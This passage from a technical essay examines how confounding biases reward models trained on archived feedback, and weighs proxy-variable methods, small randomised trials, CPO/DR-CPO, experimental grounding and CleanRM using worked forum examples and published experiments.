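In the forum example, suppose one model reads the same text twice, so that $W = Z$ and both are the formula marker. Technical answers with and without the marker still differ by 17.6 points in upvotes, but they now differ by 100 points in $W$, so the ratio is 0.176 instead of 2. The marker is present for 68% of technical answers and 32% of plain ones, a gap of 36 points. The correction is therefore 0.176 × 36 = 6.4 points, and the estimate is +7.6, the same as adjusting for a single noisy proxy. Using two different models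 on the same text helps only where their errors differ. If an author quotes an equation as a joke, both models may label the thread as expert. Shared errors like this make the proxies agree more than the thread type alone would explain, which shrinks the ratio and makes the correction too small.

For a harder test, Chen and colleagues took real notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and simulated the treatment and outcome. They used two open language models, Flan-T5 and OLMo, to infer diagnoses from the notes. Two combinations of diagnosis and notes passed the check: heart failure inferred from ultrasound and nursing notes, and narrowed heart arteries inferred from ultrasound and radiology notes. In both, the estimate had low bias and its interval contained the true effect.

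Because the diagnoses were known, the researchers could also measure how strongly the proxies were related among patients with the same diagnosis, where the odds ratio should be 1. In the three main settings it was 1.6 to 2.4 when Flan-T5 read both notes, and 1.1 to 1.3 when a different model read each note. They suspect that Flan-T5 tends to give similar answers whatever the note says. For narrowed arteries read from radiology and nursing notes, even the two-model version failed the check. Some of those patients had lung cancer, which the analysis hadn't recorded and which influenced both notes. For high blood pressure, the two models were right 49% and 52% of the time, less often than if they had always answered no.

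Two passes are limited evidence for the check, and one was narrow, with an interval that ended at 1.995, just below the limit of 2. That limit also shouldn't be carried over to other data. If a confounder is present in half of the cases, two independent proxies that are each right 80% of the time have an odds ratio of 4.5, so the check would reject them even though they are valid and more informative than most. Two models that both react to a writer's fluency and detect nothing about the thread could have an odds ratio of 1.5 and pass. Chen and colleagues leave the limit to the analyst's knowledge of the field and acknowledge that a badly chosen one can fail to screen out biased estimates.

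### What a reward model would need

In the invented forum, a developer could extend the correction from one feature to whole texts. The developer would subtract the estimated ratio of 2 from the label of every answer whose question had an early upvote, then train the reward model to predict the adjusted labels. These average 0.62 − 2 × 0.46 = −0.30 for technical answers and 0.48 − 2 × 0.34 = −0.20 for plain ones, which gives the correct gap of 0.10 in favor of plain answers. Unlike DeconfoundLM, this method requires no record of the confounder. It would also remove thread type's influence on the reward for length or tone, as long as thread type adds the same amount to every answer's upvote rate and is the only link between early question votes and the text. Within a thread type, the adjusted labels have about five times the variance of the original ones.

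A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no reward model for text trained with two proxies. The closest papers address other problems. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proximal inference to express a confounded reward in terms of observable variables, but for sequences of decisions rather than texts. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports about 65% higher reward in toy offline problems when a policy is given a single proxy. In one of these problems, the best advertising bid equals the user's hidden value, so much of the gain may come from knowing more about each user rather than from removing bias. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) treats text as a noisy measurement of the confounder, but its training data must contain the true confounder. In recommender systems, *Debiasing Recommendation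 by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023) requires less of the proxies because it also uses a record of which items each user saw, which public forum dumps rarely include.

To use Chen and colleagues' method, a developer must first name the confounder, because the prompt has to ask about it. The prompt could ask "Is this writer a specialist?", but a developer who doesn't know how a corpus was produced may not know what to ask. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, offers a method that learns a short summary of the proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable, without assigning roles to the proxies. This could suit text embeddings, since the usual bridge equations become unstable when the proxies have many dimensions, but the proxies must still contain the relevant information.

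The developer also needs two earlier texts per person that are related only through the confounder and the recorded facts. Chen and colleagues suggest two social media posts by the same individual. I doubt this works as well as their clinical notes, which came from different professionals. Two posts by one author share dialect, temperament and writing skill, and skill affects votes directly. Pairing an earlier post by the answerer with one by the asker would avoid some of this, but the answerer's post would still reveal skill as well as thread type. Suitable texts are even harder to find for readers, because anonymous vote totals don't link voters to anything they wrote. Chat logs are more promising, since a user who rates answers may have several earlier conversations on file. They also have a confounder we can name, the aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar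 studied.

Finally, the votes must not affect the proxies. An archive that stores only the latest version of each post may contain an "earlier" text that its author rewrote after seeing how the later answer was received. $Z$ also must not affect the votes directly, so an earlier post can't serve as $Z$ if it won its author followers who now upvote everything the author writes.

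## Checking and correcting with a small randomised sample

Instruments and proxies depend on assumptions that we can't verify from the votes. Random assignment removes confounding by design, so even a small trial can measure an effect without those assumptions.

Suppose the invented forum's developer shows technical answers to 400 readers and plain answers to 400 others, with experts and casual readers equally represented in both groups. The expected upvote rates are 50% and 60%, so the trial should find an effect of about −10 points, with a margin of error of 7. That would rule out the archive's +14. The developer can use the trial as a test, rejecting any reward model that ranks technical style higher. The developer can also use it as an anchor, measuring the archive's error on some texts to estimate the error on the rest.

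Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, use the example of a door with two buttons to show how observational and interventional data differ. Button A opens the door when a light is red, which is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. Suppose a colour-blind onlooker watches someone who can see the light and always presses the right button. The door opens every time, so its success rate doesn't show which button works better for someone who can't see the light, but pressing buttons at random would. The observations do give a lower bound. The door opened after button A on 60% of occasions, so always pressing A must work at least that often. The forum's archive gives similar bounds. Of its 1,000 answers, 310 were technical and upvoted and 500 were plain, so approval of technical style across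 the whole forum must lie between 31% and 81%. Gasse and colleagues combine both kinds of data in one model with a hidden variable, though they tested it only on toy problems.

### The Upworthy headlines

Loghmani used real experiments to measure what a model loses without randomised comparisons. The news site Upworthy ran A/B tests, showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines or images for the same article and counting clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of these tests. On average, each version had about 3,570 viewers and 54 clicks.

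Loghmani took the tests that varied only the headline and, within each test, kept every pair of headlines whose click rates differed significantly. One group of models learned from these pairs. The other group learned from one randomly chosen headline per test, to imitate a site that has only historical logs. Both groups then had to pick the better headline in 8,387 new pairs.

The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. With a 12-billion-parameter language model, training on A/B comparisons gave 0.82 and training on single headlines gave 0.74. If the differences in predicted score follow bell curves, these values mean that the models ordered about 74% and 68% of the pairs correctly. Larger models did better with both kinds of training, but the gap stayed about the same.

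Some of the gap may not be due to randomisation. The first group learned from 27,745 headlines and the second from 7,285. (Loghmani's text gives 8,499 for the second, but only the lower figure matches the stated share of 26%.) Loghmani could have avoided this difference by training the first group on pairs containing only 7,285 headlines. The groups also had different losses. The first learned which headline in a pair won, while the second learned to predict each headline's click rate. This difference is partly a benefit of the A/B data, since comparing headlines within a test cancels out the effects of the article's topic and date, and that comparison requires more than one headline per test.

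The single-headline data are also cleaner than a real log. Upworthy's editors chose which headline to publish after seeing the test results, and usually picked a successful one, whereas Loghmani chose at random. The 0.74 therefore shows that click rates from different articles contain useful information about headlines, but results from a forum archive could be worse. Both figures are also probably higher than they would be for all pairs, because the test pairs exclude close contests. With average-sized groups and an overall click rate of 1.5%, two click rates must differ by about 0.57 percentage points to be significant.

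### Choosing the penalty

Developers usually hold back part of their data to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns. For the 12-billion-parameter model trained on single headlines, the prediction error on held-back click rates was lowest at a penalty of 18,000, but the best penalty on the randomised pairs was 50,000. The best penalty was also higher on randomised pairs at other model sizes, and larger models generally needed a larger penalty.

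Loghmani attributes this to confounding that the held-back data share with the training data. Average click rates followed nearly the same monthly pattern in both, with correlations of 96% to 97%. A model that associates certain words with months of high click rates therefore predicts held-back click rates better, even if it has learned nothing more about how headlines affect clicks. The models' predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely at the penalties that worked best on randomised pairs, which supports this explanation.

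However, the two criteria would differ even without confounding. A heavy penalty pulls all predictions towards the average, which increases the squared error but leaves the order of two headlines unchanged. To distinguish the effect of confounding from that of the change of measure, Loghmani could have chosen the penalty by how well the model ranked held-back headlines from different tests. If the best penalty were again about 50,000, the change of measure would account for the discrepancy.

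The practical advice holds under either explanation, because a developer should choose settings by how well they work on the task that matters. A few hundred randomised pairs can be enough to choose one number, but the developer needs different pairs for the final test.

### Errors in the dates and in the randomisation

The sharp rise in Upworthy's traffic that Loghmani dates to the end of 2023 must have happened in 2013, because the archive runs from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. Loghmani connects the rise with a US election, but there was no national election in 2013. The site's own growth is a simpler explanation. Matias and colleagues note that by the end of 2013 people were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world.

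The correct date matters because, as Matias (2024) reports, the tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, 22% of the archive, were probably not properly randomised. The likely cause was a cache, a system that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It apparently showed everyone one version until the copy expired, then showed everyone the next. The versions therefore reached different audiences at different times. According to Upworthy's staff, the audience could change from one day to the next, for instance when fans of a celebrity arrived to read a popular article.

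The archive's team advises against using these tests to study cause and effect, and has marked them in the data. Loghmani's account of the data does not mention excluding them. Keeping only significant pairs could raise the share of faulty tests, since equally good headlines can seem to differ in quality when they are shown to different groups of readers. The damage may still be small, since seven research teams that had used the archive reanalysed their data without the suspect tests and none of their findings changed materially.

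Some versions had too many viewers, which revealed the fault. If 7,000 people are split at random between two headlines, each group should have 3,500, give or take about 80. A split of 3,700 to 3,300 would almost never happen by chance. Anyone using randomised data that someone else collected can run this check in minutes.

### Causal preference optimisation

A trial can also train a chatbot directly. Lin and colleagues call their method for this causal preference optimisation, or CPO. Let $g(x)=E[Y(x)]$ be the average response if everyone read text $x$, and let $P^f(x)$ be the probability that chatbot $f$ writes it. The chatbot's value is the average response to its texts,

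$$V(f)=\sum_x P^f(x)\,g(x).$$

The trial's texts come from another distribution, $P^R$. Multiplying and dividing by $P^R(x)$ gives

$$V(f)=\sum_x P^R(x)\,\frac{P^f(x)}{P^R(x)}\,g(x)=E_R\!\left[\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\,Y\right],$$

where $E_R$ is an average over the trial. Random assignment justifies the last step, because it makes the average response among those who read $x$ equal to $g(x)$. This is inverse weighting again, with the chatbot's own distribution as the target. CPO adjusts $f$ to raise the weighted average.

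In the forum's trial, half of the answers are technical. For a chatbot that writes plain answers 80% of the time, each plain answer has a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and each technical answer has a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The estimated value is $0.5\times1.6\times60+0.5\times0.4\times50=58\%$, which is correct.

Weights for whole texts are much less stable than weights for two styles, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Tokens are the word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. If the chatbot gives each of 130 tokens a probability 5% higher than the trial's distribution does, the text's weight is $1.05^{130}$, or about 570.

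### Adding an outcome model

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a reward model $\hat g$, which can come from a large and possibly confounded archive. The estimated value is

$$\hat V(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P^f(\tilde X_j)}{P^{0}(\tilde X_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde X_j).$$

The second sum is the reward model's score for the chatbot. It uses $m$ texts $\tilde X_j$ from a fixed language model with distribution $P^0$, weighted to resemble the chatbot's texts, which avoids generating new texts at every training step. The first sum adds a correction for the reward model's error, measured on the $n$ trial responses.

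Suppose $\hat g$ comes from the unlabelled forum archive and predicts 62% for technical answers and 48% for plain ones. In the trial, technical answers get 50%, 12 points below the prediction, and plain ones get 60%, 12 points above it.

| Chatbot | Reward model's opinion | Correction from the trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% technical | 59.2% | −7.2 | 52% |
| 80% plain | 50.8% | +7.2 | 58% |

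The reward model scores the wrong chatbot higher, and the correction reverses the order. If the first sum used archive votes instead of trial responses, the differences between votes and predictions would average zero for each style, so the correction would change nothing.

The estimate is doubly robust because errors in its two components multiply. If the developer uses an estimate $\hat P^R$ instead of the true distribution, the bias is

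$$\sum_x P^f(x)\left(\frac{P^R(x)}{\hat P^R(x)}-1\right)\big(g(x)-\hat g(x)\big),$$

which is zero when either bracket is zero for every text. Lin and colleagues' guarantee rests on the first bracket, on the grounds that experimenters know how they assigned the texts. Nobody knows this for an archive. There, the method works only if the reward model is right, which requires a record of every confounder.

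In a crowdsourced dataset, the experimenters know that each rater got a text at random from the collection, so $P^R$ is $1/n$ for each of the $n$ texts and zero for all others. But a chatbot writes texts outside the collection, which violates the overlap condition. Lin and colleagues instead estimated $P^R$ with a language model fine-tuned on the collection, and justified this as a way to reduce noise. The fine-tuned model gives new texts some probability, but $P^R$ is then estimated rather than known, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their method.

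The reward model is also supposed to make the estimate more precise. For the chatbot that writes 80% plain answers, the archive's reward model reduces the variance by 28% if $m$ is very large, but predicting 55% for every text would reduce it by 30%. In this example, the benefit comes from subtracting a typical response before applying uneven weights, and the style preference learned from the archive makes the estimate slightly less precise.

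### Hate speech and Hong Kong

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on two datasets. The first contains comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The second contains short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong, which the original researchers had assembled at random from prepared passages. Each respondent read one text and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. The table shows the estimated value of each trained model, where higher is better. The last two columns add up to the total for Hong Kong.

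| Training method | Hate speech | Hong Kong, total | Outcome model's opinion | Correction from randomised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.219 | 24.5 | 24.8 | −0.3 |
| Outcome model only | 0.244 | 22.3 | 25.0 | −2.8 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 26.0 | 24.7 | +1.3 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.2 | 24.9 | +0.3 |

In the Hong Kong figures, the chatbot trained to score well on the outcome model ranks first of the four when judged by that model alone. After correction with the randomised responses, it ranks last, below plain imitation. On hate speech, where the outcome was easier to predict, training on the outcome model alone did almost as well as DR-CPO.

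GPT-4 also compared the models' texts on 2,000 prompts per dataset. DR-CPO beat imitation and the outcome model on the hate speech dataset, and CPO beat both on the Hong Kong dataset. To check GPT-4's judgments, Lin and colleagues collected 600 human judgments on 200 of the Hong Kong comparisons. People agreed with each other only weakly, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people choose each text about half the time, that score means two people agree on about 59% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

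For the confounding test, the team reversed the sign of the Hong Kong scores used to train the outcome model, so that 60 became −60, and left the randomised part unchanged. Training on the outcome model alone then produced significantly worse texts. CPO was unaffected because it has no outcome model, and DR-CPO improved.

Negating every score is a severe corruption, but it is an odd way to simulate confounding because it reverses every preference equally and can be undone by negating the scores again. In the invented forum, thread type reverses the effect of style but needn't reverse the effect of clarity or accuracy, and no single operation on the scores undoes that. Lin and colleagues also leave the improvement in DR-CPO to be explained in future work. A reversed outcome model should make the estimate noisier, and because $P^R$ was estimated too, the theorem doesn't rule out bias. The improvement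 suggests that the test can't measure small differences reliably, or that this outcome model was of little use even before the reversal.

### Experimental grounding

An archive usually covers more kinds of text and reader than a trial can. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, therefore use the trial to learn only the archive's error, and extrapolate that. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect of a treatment for cases with features $x$, and $\omega(x)$ the difference that the archive shows. The method has three steps:

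1. Estimate $\omega(x)$ from the archive with any suitable model.
2. For each trial participant, multiply the outcome $Y$ by $1/e$ if they received the treatment and by $-1/(1-e)$ if they did not, where $e$ is the probability of treatment. The result is very noisy, but its average at $x$ is $\tau(x)$.
3. Subtract the archive's estimate from this number, fit a linear function $\theta^\top x$ to the differences, and add the fitted function to $\hat\omega(x)$ everywhere.

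Suppose technical style has a true effect of −10 points at every question length, but the archive's estimate is biased upward by 8 points per 100 words. The archive then shows −2 points for questions of 100 words, +6 for 200 and +22 for 400. A trial limited to questions of 100 and 200 words shows −10 for both, so the corrections are −8 and −16. Extrapolating linearly gives a correction of −32 at 400 words, which produces the correct estimate, 22 − 32 = −10. But if the bias stops growing at 200 words, the archive shows +6 at 400 words too, and the same correction gives 6 − 32 = −26. The trial cannot reveal this error because it includes no questions longer than 200 words.

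Kallus and colleagues prove that the method finds the true effect, given enough data, if the bias is linear in the recorded features, the archive covers everyone in the trial, and the features vary enough within the trial to fit the line. Linearity is a weaker assumption than no confounding in the archive, because a bias of zero is also linear. The true effect can have any shape, since the method uses the archive to estimate its detail.

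They tested this on a Tennessee experiment that had assigned 4,218 pupils to small or regular classes. They kept a random 10% to 50% of the pupils from rural and inner-city schools as the trial. To create a confounded archive, they removed the better-scoring half of the remaining pupils in small classes and hid the type of area. The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the full experiment's results than those from either source alone. But removing the better-scoring half lowers the apparent benefit of small classes for nearly every kind of pupil, and a linear correction is well suited to such a broad shift.

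In the invented forum, the bias equals 40 points times the gap between the expert shares of the two styles' audiences. That gap need not be linear in anything an archive records. A text embedding would allow a more flexible correction, but with 1,000 numbers per text, the method needs more than 1,000 trial responses just to determine a unique line.

### CleanRM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from a small set of trusted labels instead of a trial. Some of them also worked on CausalRM and ImplicitRM. CausalRM's correction for wrong feedback requires the error rates. CleanRM estimates them separately for each text $x$, with $\mu(x)$ the rate for liked responses and $\nu(x)$ the rate for disliked ones. If a share $p(x)$ of the true labels are positive, the share of positive marks is

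$$m(x)=\big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,p(x)+\nu(x).$$

Letting the error rates vary between texts makes it possible to correct a reversed ranking. In the invented forum, rates of $\mu=0,\ \nu=0.24$ for technical answers turn a true 50% into the archive's 62%, while rates of $\mu=0.2,\ \nu=0$ for plain answers turn a true 60% into 48%. A single pair of rates shared by all texts cannot reverse the ranking unless marks are wrong more often than right, because otherwise $m$ always rises with $p$. CleanRM was designed for mistaken labels, but in principle it can also remove confounding, as long as the trusted labels come from the right readers.

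A small network predicts the two rates, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, from a text's embedding. CleanRM uses them to convert each mark $r$, which is 0 or 1, into a recovered label $(r-\hat\nu)/(1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu)$. It then uses optimal transport to match the noisy texts and their recovered labels with the trusted texts and labels, so that the total difference in text and label between matched items is as small as possible. The network adjusts its rates to reduce this total further, and a second network learns the reward from the recovered labels.

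The trusted labels don't determine both rates. If $p$ is 60% and $m$ is 50%, the rates could be $\mu=0.3,\ \nu=0.2$, or $\mu=1/6,\ \nu=0$. This ambiguity doesn't affect the reward, which needs only the average recovered label, and that is 60% in both cases. Pan and colleagues' theorem that the method finds the true rates has a more serious problem, because it assumes that the recovered labels come to have the same distribution as the true ones. With $\mu=0.3$ and $\nu=0.2$, the recovered labels are 1.6 and −0.4, while the true labels are 1 and 0, so only the averages can match. The evidence for CleanRM therefore comes from its experiments.

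Those experiments use the same three datasets as the ImplicitRM experiments. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels as trusted and flipped some of the others, each with a probability that depended on a reward model's prediction for the text. The table shows $R^2$ on unaltered test labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
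| CleanRM with one error rate for all texts | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several competing methods had a lower average absolute error. Chatbots trained with its rewards gave safer answers. On HarmBench, one based on Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 without correction and 0.75 with the best competing method. When the trusted labels were cut to a fifth, or 1% of the training data, $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF, even at the highest noise level in that test.

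The comparison omits the simplest alternative, a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, so the trusted 5% is roughly 1,800 labels. All the methods trained a small network on top of an existing reward model, and that network might learn a good deal from 1,800 correct examples. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the noisy 95% contributed.

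### How large the sample must be

The sample size needed depends on the question and the size of the true effect. If technical style actually lowers approval by 10 points, a developer needs about 70 readers per style for an 80% chance of detecting that the archive's estimate of +14 is wrong. Establishing that technical style lowers approval at all takes about 400 readers per style, or nearly 10,000 if the true effect is −2 points.

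A developer can check 20 features in one trial by varying them all independently across the texts, so that every response provides information about each feature. Guarding against false alarms across 20 tests raises the number of readers needed to detect a 10-point effect only from about 400 to 730 on each side. The harder task is producing texts that differ in only one feature.

A large archive can't replace many of these responses when the outcome is a single vote. Most of the variation in votes is among readers who see the same style of answer, and even a perfect reward model can't predict it from the text. With technical and plain answers equally common, knowing the true approval of each style would reduce the variance of the estimated overall approval by only 1%. The archive is more useful for showing which topics or kinds of text have unusual effects, if its bias has a simple form.

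### Paid raters and forum readers

Random assignment on a crowdsourcing platform prevents raters from choosing what they read, but it doesn't control who signs up. Suppose that, unlike in the original forum, technical style raises approval by 10 points among experts and lowers it by 20 among casual readers. The average effect on a readership split equally between them is −5 points. If 90% of the paid raters resemble casual readers, a perfectly randomised trial gives an estimate of −17 points. Weighting the raters by expertise corrects this, but only if the developer measured expertise and recruited enough experts.

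The task differs too, because a rater is paid to read both answers in full, while a forum reader may skim one and leave. Kallus and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features respond alike inside and outside the trial, and they note that this assumption fails if knowing about the study changes how people react. If the archive is old, its original readers may be gone and tastes may have changed.

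Any gap between the archive and the trial therefore combines confounding with differences in people, task and date. Experimental grounding and CleanRM remove the whole gap without separating these causes. This suits a developer who wants to satisfy people like the raters, but not one who wants to know what the forum's readers preferred.

The archive provides a partial check on whether the raters represent the forum's readers. Whatever the confounding, the archive implies that between 31% and 81% of those readers approve of technical style. If only 20% of raters approve of such answers, and the shortfall is too large to be chance, the raters can't be representative of those readers. An approval rate inside the range is little evidence that they are. On a live forum, the developer can avoid most of this problem by randomising what ordinary readers see.

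### What a benchmark can prove

A simulation can show that a method fails, or that it works when its assumptions hold. Because the researchers chose how the bias arises, the results don't establish that those assumptions hold on a forum. In CleanRM's tests, the error rates are computed from a reward model's predictions, so a similar model can estimate them from the text. In the invented forum, the errors depend on thread type, which may not be apparent from the wording. The trusted labels in the tests also come from the same source as the other labels. For UltraFeedback, that source is GPT-4, so success there means recovering GPT-4's scores rather than human preferences.

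A more convincing test would pair a real archive with a randomised trial on the same texts and readers. The developer would use part of the trial to correct the reward model and keep the rest for testing. They would then compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one and with a model trained only on the first part of the trial. If the trial-only model does as well as the corrected one, the archive has added nothing. The test set must also be large enough to tell the models apart, since 400 pairs would give accuracy only to within about 5 percentage points. Loghmani's headline study comes closest to this design, with real clicks and a randomised test set, but it used randomly chosen headlines in place of a genuine log and did not try DeconfoundLM on the headline data.
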